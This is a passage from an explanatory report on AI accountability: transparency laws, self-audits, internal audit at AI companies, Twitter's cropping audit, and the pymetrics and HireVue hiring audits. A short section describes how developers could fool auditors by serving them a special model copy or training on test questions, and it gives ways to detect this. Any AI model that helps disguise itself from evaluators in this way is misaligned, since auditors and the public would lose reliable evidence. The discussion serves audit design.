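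Google's and OpenAI's explanations have some merit, since a small trial carries less risk than a full launch and a minor update may not need hundreds of pages. But the companies chose the labels "experimental" and "frontier" themselves, and people who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first week got the same model whatever Google called the release. Published cards can also lack detail, as Google DeepMind's did on the architecture of Gemini Robotics ER 2.

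Of the companies that declined to submit reports to the 2025 Index, one told the researchers that it was not an AI developer, another that its team was too busy, and a third that this kind of transparency didn't suit a company selling to businesses. The third excuse is the weakest, because the three companies with the highest scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

### When documentation becomes a legal account

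If the supplier of the identity checker invents an error rate, the bank will probably have to rely on its contract or on general laws against deceptive trading. Developers of the most powerful models have more specific duties, which make them answerable for their documents to a forum in Bovens's sense.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it covers frontier developers, which train a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500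 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in a system card or model card.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. A catastrophic risk is a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving a biological weapon. A false claim about error rates for older women would not normally fall within that definition.

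Some key terms are open to dispute. Giving outsiders a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer might try to defend a late report by calling a public preview an evaluation. A large developer's own framework also describes how it decides which modifications are substantial enough to require a new report.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments signed in March 2026 brought the Act close to California's law. The main difference is that New York is creating an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services with broad power to write rules, which California's Office of Emergency Services lacks. The firm also warned in April 2026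 that both state laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge.

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation on the model's design, training and testing, and to give it to regulators on request. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The duties began in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026.

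| Law | Who can act | Maximum penalty | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The Attorney General, through a civil lawsuit | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Permitted redactions; summaries of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | The Department of Financial Services and the Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Permitted redactions; summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use |
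| AI Act (EU) | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The technical documentation |

The American fines are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million fine under SB 53 is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe it, although fines for several violations could add up. In Europe, a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Amendments in California cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* records a cut in New York from $10 million and $30 million.

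Confidentiality limits what the public can learn. In both states, a developer may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction where it can, and keep the full text for five years. Large developers also send officials a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. California exempts these summaries from its public records law. The EU keeps more from the public, because most of the documentation it requires from providers isn't meant for publication. Members of the public can't check that documentation, but the Commission can fine a provider for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information on request.

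Punishing false statements could also discourage true ones. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that companies would find it safer not to discuss catastrophic risk at all. The good-faith exception reduces this danger, and large developers can't stay completely silent because they must publish summaries. But the statute sets no minimum level of detail for those summaries, so cautious companies can still keep them short.

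The effect of California's SB 53 will depend largely on enforcement. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while letting government verify what they claim. It lists important choices that California still has to make, including how detailed the safety frameworks should be. The law also defines reportable incidents narrowly, mostly requiring death, injury or catastrophic harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI. A model may therefore have had serious incidents even if its developer had none to report under the law.

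### Who chooses the questions

The case for voluntary documentation is that it improves developers' habits and helps buyers compare products. Several companies set up internal processes to respond to the Index, which is some evidence that documentation improves habits. The high scores of companies that sell to businesses are consistent with the benefit to buyers, though they don't prove that customers made these companies more open.

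The main objection is that the author chooses the questions. A developer can publish 300 accurate pages on the risks it decided to measure and omit the one that matters to a particular reader. The new state laws only partly solve this, because they require large developers to report on assessments made under frameworks they wrote themselves. Illinois will also require an outside audit from 2028, but California doesn't. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to fix every test in a statute, but officials could still ask their own questions and revise them each year.

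Outside researchers already set the Index's questions, but they can't compel anyone to answer. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024 and seven did in 2025, when the questions became harder. The European Commission can demand documents and information from a provider, and New York's new office will be able to write rules on what developers must disclose.

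## Auditing one's own system

Most of what a developer publishes about a model starts as work by its own staff. In a self-audit, staff can inspect the training data and code and question the people who built the system. They can do this before launch, whereas outsiders usually have to wait until the product is in use and may already have harmed someone.

### A procedure in five stages

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues set out a procedure for self-audits, which they describe as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". All but one of them worked at Google, including Mitchell and Gebru, who had led the proposals for model cards and datasheets. Because there is no agreed standard, auditors following the procedure compare a product with the company's own declared principles, such as privacy or fairness. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that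 critics had already called such principles vague.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the product is for, whom it could affect and how similar products have fared | From the product and engineering teams: product requirements and a statement of principles. From the auditors: an ethical review and a social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them and start a list of possible failures | A map of the people involved, an overview of the system, a review of past records and interview notes |
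| Artifact collection | Check that the expected records exist | From the product team: a model card and a datasheet. From the auditors: a checklist |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail | From the auditors: test results and a chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and recommend changes | From the auditors: a final risk analysis and a summary report. From auditors and engineers together: a plan for fixing the problems |

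The list of possible failures connects the stages. It follows failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method in which engineers write down each way a design could go wrong and what would happen if it did. The auditors use the social impact assessment and the interviews to judge how severe each failure would be, and their tests to judge how likely it is. They then rate each risk high, medium or low. Because the list also determines what they test first, a failure that nobody thought of may go untested.

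Model cards and datasheets serve as evidence in the third stage. If they are missing, the auditors can sometimes write them or make the product team write them late.

After the tests, the auditors present their findings to the company's leadership and the product team, and agree on a plan for repairs. They keep all the papers in a design history file, an idea borrowed from makers of medical devices, so that someone can later reconstruct who decided what. Raji and colleagues say who should write most of these documents but not who should sign them. A company that adopts the procedure should decide who signs, so that the file also shows who accepted the risk. For instance, the product's manager could sign the repair plan and the head of the audit team could sign the summary report.

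The procedure also leaves two larger decisions to the company: which systems to audit, and how large a problem must be to count as a failure. An auditor of the identity checker described earlier would report the gap between its error rates for groups A and B, and the product team would ask how close the two rates must be. Raji and colleagues expect this question and suggest that companies could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering, but offer none.

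### How a finding can hold up a launch

Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an invented consultancy, Company X, that builds AI systems. One client runs photo booths and wants a camera that takes the picture when the customer smiles.

At the scoping stage, the worst outcome of using the photo booth seems to be a disappointed customer. While mapping possible failures, the auditors realise that the booth could exclude autistic people and people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is less common. The datasheet then shows that about 78 per cent of the people in the training pictures are 45 or younger. In testing, the model performs worse for some under-represented groups, which conflicts with the company's principle of fairness. Its use of face data also raises a privacy question.

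The auditors could therefore recommend that Company X train a new version on more varied pictures before considering deployment. They could also ask for changes outside the model, such as leaving the smile trigger off until a customer agrees to it. Company X would approve the product only after meeting these conditions.

The other client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family that might have recovered, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. Raji and colleagues think Company X may have to stall or cancel this project, partly because its team may be unable to make the repairs this use requires.

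In both cases the auditors advise the company, but the procedure gives them no veto over its decisions. A consultancy that cancels a project presumably loses the fee.

### Where the auditors sit in a company

Many large organisations divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global association. The first line is the managers and teams who build and run a product and are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists in fields such as security and compliance, who advise the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board of directors, so the executives it examines do not control its findings.

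By this standard, a team that tests models is not an internal audit function, however good its tests are. Suppose the testers at an AI company report that a new model does not help people write malicious software. An internal auditor would ask whether the testers tried as hard as a real attacker would, whether their report reached the executive who approved the release, and whether anyone could have overruled the release rules. The team that Raji and colleagues describe falls between the second and third lines. It checks other people's work, but it also takes part in development and helps write the repair plan, so someone else should audit the repairs.

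*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how the third line might work at the developers of the most capable models. Its auditors could examine the model, the technical systems around it or the company's decision-making. Audits of a model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive and their findings are soon out of date. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and their findings stay current longer, but can miss technical failures. Equifax, the American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, yet attackers exploited a known software flaw it had left unrepaired.

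The head of internal audit, usually called the chief audit executive, proposes a plan of audits and the board approves it, so the managers being audited don't choose the scope. Hiring can still create a conflict of interest. The people who best understand an AI company's safeguards often work on its safety team, and an auditor recruited from there might have to judge controls she designed a few months earlier. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before auditors review their own earlier work.

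A company can also contract out some or all of its internal auditing. In-house staff know how the company works and can keep its secrets inside, but outsiders may not trust a company that audits itself. An outside firm can start sooner and may look more independent, but it needs access to sensitive material and may hope to sell the company other services. Under the test used here, a fully outsourced function is a contracted audit. In a shared arrangement, an internal chief audit executive keeps control of the plan and the most sensitive material, and hires specialists for particular jobs. Gomez and colleagues consider this the most flexible choice for AI developers. A company can also change its arrangement over time. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit entirely in 2018, later shared it and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

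Conditions at AI companies weaken two of internal audit's usual strengths. Auditors in other industries typically return to high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the average gap between major AI releases at about 110 days, so a company could release three models between visits. They suggest adding six- to eight-week reviews to annual audits when something unexpected happens. Internal auditors also normally have unrestricted access, but a developer has good reason to limit how many people can access a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could run a copy without safeguards. Auditors who can't see the technical evidence should say they can offer only limited assurance.

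### What AI companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that had appeared against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0 per cent, if the framework doesn't mention the matter, to 100 per cent, if it meets the highest possible standard. One researcher first scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. The overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

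Internal audit was almost absent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for it. The table also gives the scores for a board committee that oversees risk decisions and for "speak-up culture", which covers anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation.

| Company | Internal audit | Board committee | Speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | 75% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 90% |
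| G42 | 25% | 0% | 90% |
| xAI | 10% | 0% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 90% | 25% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon, Cohere, Meta | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even Microsoft's score is based on a single statement that its framework is subject to the company's normal governance, including independent internal audit. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether those auditors would assess AI risks and safeguards or only check that staff had followed procedure. G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, promises internal audits of compliance with its policy, but these audits would not show whether the policy works.

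These scores measure published promises, and the companies' practice may be better or worse. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, according to Gomez and colleagues, so Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA presumably have auditors already. The three companies' zeros show only that their safety frameworks give those auditors no role. Some scores may be out of date, since Anthropic replaced the framework behind its scores in February 2026. G42's results warrant some caution because SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped to write G42's framework.

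### Twitter's audit of its image cropping

Few companies publish a self-audit in enough detail for outsiders to judge it, but Twitter did in 2021. It audited a model it had started using in 2018 to crop pictures in users' feeds. The model, trained on records of people's eye movements, predicted which point in a picture would attract most attention, and the software cropped the picture around that point.

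Twitter had tested its image-cropping model for bias before introducing it. Staff joined two faces from different groups into one picture, recorded which face the model selected, and did this 200 times for each pair of groups. They found no racial or gender bias. The company didn't publish the method at the time, which *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) calls an oversight. Before that post appeared, users had shared pictures in which the model seemed to favour lighter-skinned people, and the company had promised to review the model again.

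Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) carried out the second audit, *Image Cropping on Twitter*, as Twitter employees. They collected labelled photographs of celebrities: 621 of Black women, 1,348 of Black men, 213 of white women and 606 of white men. For each pair of groups, they placed one random picture from each side by side and recorded which one contained the point the model selected. They repeated this 10,000 times. An unbiased model would select each group about half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) summarises the differences they found.

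| Comparison | Favoured group | How often the model chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |

The widest gap was between white women and Black men, where the model chose the white woman 63.5 per cent of the time.

The first test was probably too small to detect most of these gaps. With 200 trials, chance alone can move a result by about seven percentage points either way, so a four-point gap would usually look like noise. The test would miss even an eight-point gap nearly four times in ten. With 10,000 trials, the margin falls to about one point, but it covers only the chance involved in drawing pictures from this collection. Each picture of a white woman came up about 47 times in every set of 10,000, and a different collection of celebrities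 might have produced different gaps.

The result also depended on the method. When Yee and colleagues scored each picture separately and then compared the scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, but the preference for women remained. They suspected that the model responded to contrast, which would favour light skin against the dark backgrounds common in their pictures, but they called this explanation speculative.

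Users had also complained that the software cropped pictures of women to their bodies. Yee and colleagues examined 100 pictures of each sex and found at most three crops in each group that missed the head, usually because the model had picked out something like the number on a sports shirt. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, an audit by outsiders, used full-length photographs of women in front of logo-covered backdrops and found that Twitter's model often cropped to the body. The model's tendency to pick out text could explain both findings, but the company's auditors had chosen pictures in which the problem was rare.

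Yee and colleagues recommended abandoning this kind of cropping. They argued that equal rates between groups would still leave people with no say in how the software presented them. Twitter largely agreed. In March 2021 it began testing showing ordinary-sized photographs in full on its phone apps, and by May it had extended this to everyone, with a preview for the person posting. It also released the code for the audit.

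Two of the three researchers belonged to a team responsible for the ethics, transparency and accountability of Twitter's machine learning. Twitter disbanded that team during mass layoffs in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company.

### Whether a board can make up for missing independence

The clearest advantage of a self-audit is access, and none of the self-auditors surveyed by Costanza-Chock and colleagues complained of lacking it. The other advantage is that a company can act before release, but only if someone looks for the right problem with a good enough test. Twitter's first audit took place before release but missed the bias, and the better one came only after users had complained.

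Self-auditors may also look at too little of the system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI concerned the model and only 3 per cent concerned the full system. A company that audits a hiring model, for instance, may never examine how recruiters use the model's rankings.

The more basic weakness is that the auditors depend on the organisation they examine. Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors share its interests, and warn that audits can become reputation management. Defenders of self-audit can reply that companies already know how to deal with this. If the auditors report to the board, a product manager can't suppress their findings or sack them for reporting something unwelcome. If the board ignores them too, staff with legal or contractual protection can raise the alarm.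 Anthropic's framework, for example, lets staff report breaches anonymously to the executive in charge of the policy, and complaints about that executive can go to the board.

This reply is right about conflicts inside a company. A board can question the auditors and managers, judge their answers and dismiss people, so it is a forum in Bovens's sense. But it is part of the audited company and shares its commercial interests. A board that wants to launch a product before a competitor may be as reluctant to hear bad news as the managers are. A change of ownership can also replace the board. Musk's purchase of Twitter removed its directors and left him as the only one, so a reporting line to the old board would not have saved the ethics team.

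Whistleblowers can help only when they know something is wrong. The staff who ran Twitter's first test apparently believed its result, so they had nothing to report and would have honestly assured a board that the model was unbiased. The flaw was the size of the test, which an outsider could have spotted if the company had published the method.

Few AI companies have promised both board oversight and protection for speaking up. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI and Naver high on board oversight but low on speaking up, and the four companies that did well on speaking up scored 25 per cent or less on board oversight. A reader can give some weight to a self-audit from a company that has both protections, provided that it also publishes the test, the number of trials and what it changed afterwards. Without those details, the reader cannot check whether the company's auditors asked the right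 question.

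## Hiring an outside auditor: scope, access and control of the report

If people wouldn't trust a company's audit of itself, the company can hire an outside firm. The firm's auditors have no careers to protect inside the company, but they work under a contract that the company helped to write. The contract sets out what they may examine, who they may tell and what happens to their findings, usually before they have seen the system.

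The public seldom sees contracts for outside audits, but it can read the one between Northeastern University and pymetrics, which sells candidate-screening software. Researchers criticised pymetrics for calling the resulting study a third-party audit.

### The clauses that decide whom an audit serves

Many companies that consider an audit never sign a contract. Cathy O'Neil of the consultancy ORCAA says in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that she most often lost work because lawyers feared she would find a problem their client couldn't fix. The company could then no longer plausibly deny knowing about it. Companies that do hire an auditor have the same reason to want control over the question the auditor investigates and over the report.

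In March 2020 pymetrics agreed to pay $104,465 for an audit led by Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern. The audit concerned the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women pass a test, the women's ratio is 0.75. American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination.

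| Clause | The pymetrics contract | What an outsider would want |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does every model that pymetrics releases reach an impact ratio of 0.8 for gender and racial groups? | A question about the harm that worries applicants |
| Version and data | The current model-building code and the data behind a sample model | The version and settings that employers actually use |
| Access | Source code and read-only databases; either side may end the contract with 90 days' notice | Access that the client can't withdraw after bad news |
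| Publication | The university controls the content and may publish | The same, with a fixed date |
| Client's comments | 30 days to review a draft and remove trade secrets, with no right to edit | A public list of what the client asked to change |
| Confidentiality | Three years, with an exception for disclosures that the law requires | Freedom to warn a regulator without waiting for an order |
| Liability | The university owes pymetrics no more than the fee | A right for named outsiders to rely on the report |
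| Repairs | pymetrics may make repairs and have the report describe them | A deadline and a retest |

The first clause matters most, because none of the others can widen the audit's question. pymetrics asked whether its software met a particular commitment, a question an auditor can answer fairly clearly. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) recommends a wider inquiry that covers both how a system was built and what it does, and includes interviews with everyone from managers to the people the system affects. This gives the auditor a better chance of finding a harm that the client hadn't thought of, though the client may find the results harder to advertise.

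The clause on versions and data often depends on the client's honesty. BABL AI audits hiring tools, and its *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* makes the client responsible for supplying evidence and keeping its documents free of misrepresentation. That is fair to an auditor who can't check everything, but it means the conclusion holds only if the documents are accurate.

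A right to comment lets the client correct mistakes and repair a fault before attackers hear of it. It can also make the published report more favorable to the client than the original finding. Under the pymetrics contract, the company could begin repairs during the 30 days and have them described in the published report, while applicants whom the earlier version had rejected would get nothing. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the auditing company Parity, told The Markup that she had turned down audits when companies insisted on reviewing them before publication.

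Confidentiality can also prevent anyone from rechecking the work. The auditors had to delete pymetrics's data within 24 hours of the project's completion date but had up to 60 days after that date to submit the final report. They also promised not to use the data for any other project, even a continuation of the audit.

### What each level of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by how much of a system the auditor can reach. Its terms come partly from software testing, where a "black box" is a program whose workings the tester can't see.

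| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | That a failure exists, and how often it occurs in the test | Whether other failures exist, and what causes them |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible output | More failures for the same effort | Most internal causes |
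| White-box | The model's weights and all its internal calculations, with freedom to retrain it | Hidden abilities, worst-case behaviour and sometimes causes | How the developer chose its data, and how customers use the system |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results and staff | Where a fault came from, and whether the developer knew | Whether the running system matches its description |

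An auditor who can only query a model can prove that a fault exists by producing it, but proving that a fault is absent is much harder because nobody can try every input. The auditor also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it, which matters if some customers use the model without the filter.

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small change to an input would push the output furthest towards failure, instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on new examples. If a few harmful examples bring back an ability the developer tried to remove, the ability was still in the model but suppressed.

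Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot can look for pandering answers. One with internal access can also check whether the model's calculations differ between users who say they are conservative and users who say they are liberal. If the auditor can't find a difference, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot won't pander in this way. Finding a difference would be less conclusive, because a user's politics may affect the calculations without affecting the answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

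*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum access for an informative audit because they produce concrete evidence about the system. They also work on any type of model and carry less risk of exposing secrets. How much more access an auditor needs depends on the question. Querying a hiring tool with a large set of realistic applications may be enough to measure its pass rates, but queries are a poor way to establish that a general-purpose model has no dangerous abilities.

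Developers often object that giving auditors deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests through an interface that prevents copying, or work on the developer's premises, with legal penalties for disclosure. Similarly, pymetrics confined its auditors to a virtual machine, an isolated computer it had set up on Amazon's servers. Casper and colleagues add that employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit, may be a greater risk than auditors.

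### How a different system can pass the test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats the results of an auditor's queries as faithful to how a system behaves in practice. This holds only if the auditor and the customers are using the same system, because queries measure only the system that answers them.

A dishonest developer could give the auditor a special copy of the system, or recognise the auditor's account and send its queries to a better-behaved model. It could also train the system on test questions the developer had seen in advance, which would improve the answers without fixing the underlying fault. In each case the auditor would accurately report the behaviour of a system that the public doesn't use.

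The mismatch can also be unintentional. Suppose a vendor's standard settings pass 55 per cent of group A and 45 per cent of group B. The impact ratio is 0.82, so the tool meets the four-fifths rule. An employer with many applicants then raises the cut-off, so that only 12 per cent of group A and 8 per cent of group B pass. The ratio falls to 0.67, although the model is the same.

An auditor can reduce these risks by keeping the test questions secret and sending some of them through ordinary customer accounts at unannounced times. With more access, it can compare digital fingerprints of the audited model file and the file in service, check the settings, and examine a sample of real decisions. A contract that allows only one session on a test account rules out most of these checks.

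### Two audits of hiring software

HireVue and pymetrics both paid for audits in 2020, and both could afterwards quote a favourable conclusion. The auditors had done very different work.

| | HireVue, by ORCAA | pymetrics, by Northeastern |
|---|---|---|
| System | Ready-made assessments for people early in their careers | The standard process for building a screening model |
| Question | How could this fail, and for whom? | Does the process enforce the four-fifths rule? |
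| Access | Documents, staff and interested groups; no examination of code or training data | Source code, the data behind one client's model, documents and staff |
| Who released the results | HireVue | The auditors, and pymetrics as co-author of a paper |
| Conclusion | The assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" | pymetrics "passed", subject to stated limits |

#### HireVue

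HireVue's software scored candidates on recorded answers and games, then ranked them. The highest-ranked went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the auditors asked HireVue's staff, a customer, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the algorithm could fail. The auditors and HireVue then agreed which concerns were most serious and what the company would do about them.

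This method revealed a problem that a narrower test might have missed. HireVue set aside about 5 per cent of videos for a person to score, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue began scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often videos went to a person. ORCAA does not report what scores those candidates then received, so readers can't tell whether the change helped them.

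ORCAA's eight-page report describes HireVue's bias tests but gives no pass rates for any group. ORCAA also took HireVue's word for which fixes it had made, and a study of accents was unfinished. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told HR Brew (*What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?*, 2022) that the company had supplied every analysis ORCAA requested and had not limited its access. If so, ORCAA chose a method that did not involve examining the code. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit.

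HireVue controlled the release of ORCAA's audit report. Its January 2021 announcement quoted the favourable conclusion, and on ORCAA's own website, *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021) directed visitors to HireVue for the report. They had to sign a legal agreement before reading it, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*.

HireVue's (2021) announcement called the assessment that ORCAA had examined "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the assessment was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business, and that the audit was not comprehensive. The audit excluded assessments built to an individual employer's requirements. The announcement mentioned neither limit, although it did say that the audit concerned early-career candidates.

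Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit to get good publicity. HireVue disputed this. Zuloaga told The Markup that ORCAA had asked to focus on one case, and that this case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. Her explanation accounts for the narrow scope, but the word "representative" still contradicts the auditor's description. Critics could see the contradiction only because HireVue had released the report, which few companies did.

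#### pymetrics

pymetrics asks applicants to play twelve games and looks for those whose results resemble the results of an employer's best staff. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, asked five questions about how it builds and checks these models.

1. *Does the code calculate the impact ratio correctly?* It did, for the seven gender and racial groups that American regulators use.
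2. *Do the models use race or gender as inputs?* They didn't. pymetrics used this information only to check the results.
3. *Could an employer get a biased model past the check by supplying doctored data?* The auditors tried and failed.
4. *Would pymetrics catch its own staff's mistakes?* Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from releasing an unchecked model. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors thought reasonable.
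5. *Does the way pymetrics fills in missing game results distort the check?* Some groups had more missing results than others, but the model that the auditors tested still met the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

The last result is less reassuring for applicants to an employer that accepts only the top tenth. The auditors also made no claims about models that pymetrics had customised for particular clients. They assumed the company had given them representative code and data and, as a check, watched one of its data scientists build and release a model.

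To protect their independence, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues had pymetrics pay the university instead of the researchers, kept the right to publish bad results, and put the contract online. Some of their descriptions of their safeguards were too generous. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* describes all payments as "up-front", but under the contract the last third was due up to 30 days after the work ended. Wilson's *Algorithm Audits* states that pymetrics did not know the planned tests in advance, but the contract had already outlined one of them, training models on groups made up entirely or almost entirely of white men.

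The auditors alone wrote the final report, with one section redacted at pymetrics's request. Four of the later conference paper's eight authors were pymetrics employees, including the chief executive. Wilson and colleagues state that these employees did not materially write or alter the methods or results. That may be right, but readers cannot verify it from the joint paper, so the separate report is better evidence of what the auditors concluded.

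The more serious criticism is that the audit's scope was too narrow. Before it began, Wilson's team agreed not to dispute the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of groups, such as Black women. The team also did not examine whether the games identify people who would be good at the job. Choosing candidates by lottery would normally satisfy the four-fifths rule too, so passing it does not show that the games work. *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) instead proposes audits that uncover the assumptions behind hiring tools. Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, an organisation that trains AI auditors, told HR Brew that work like the pymetrics and HireVue audits was "a consulting gig", because the field had no independent standards or certified auditors.

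Wilson and colleagues reply that hiring law gave them an unusually clear standard, and that an auditor needs one to reach an objective result. They argue that pymetrics could have faced a legal challenge if it had chosen a less accurate model to protect combinations of groups, which the regulators' rules did not cover. As computer scientists, they felt unqualified to judge the games, but they urged the company to publish its confidential validation studies. They defend the fee by arguing that a norm of unpaid audits would exploit graduate students and exclude people who can't afford to work for nothing.

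Their reply justifies a narrow audit as long as nobody treats it as a broad one. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the case as an example of accountable AI done well, which is a fair description of pymetrics's openness about its code. Employers could learn from the audit that the company kept its promise on pass rates, but not whether the product worked.

A tool needs a new audit when its owner or version changes. Harver has since acquired pymetrics (The Walrus, *Companies Are Outsourcing Job Interviews to AI. What Could Go Wrong?*). BABL AI audited Harver's software under New York City's rule (*Summary of Bias Audit Results*, 2025). In a summary published with the audit, Harver claims that complying with the audit requirements ensures that its tools are "fair and unbiased", but passing a test of selection rates cannot establish that.

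### What a rejected applicant can demand

A contracted auditor's clearest legal duties are to its client. Northeastern University owed pymetrics a report, reasonable professional effort and protection of its secrets. The contract gave employers and job applicants no rights against the university. They would have to sue under general law, such as negligence or misrepresentation. That law varies by jurisdiction, and a claim often depends on whether the person suing relied on the auditor's statement. An employer that bought pymetrics's software because of the report might be able to show this, but a rejected applicant would find it much harder because she has probably never seen the report.

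An auditor also has a reputation to protect among researchers, journalists and future clients. This may encourage careful work, but it doesn't oblige the auditor to explain an applicant's score or retest the tool on her behalf.

The vendor may also send the candidate elsewhere. HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) says that employers make the hiring decisions and that candidates must therefore take any challenge to the employer. HireVue gives employers a feedback report that they can share with each candidate, so she could start by asking the employer for it.

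Her legal claim is usually strongest against the employer. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers both deliberate discrimination in hiring and neutral-looking methods that produce substantially different results for protected groups. The employer may cite a successful audit in its defence. Her lawyer should ask whether the auditor examined the version and cut-off the employer used, and what the pass rates were among the employer's applicants. Neither ORCAA nor Wilson's team covered customised versions, so their conclusions would be weak evidence about one.

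Outsiders can also go to a regulator. *In re HireVue* records that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that HireVue was using facial recognition while denying it. HireVue phased out facial analysis, but its chief executive attributed the decision to bad press and an internal review, and the phase-out began before ORCAA started work.

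## Testing whether a paid auditor is independent

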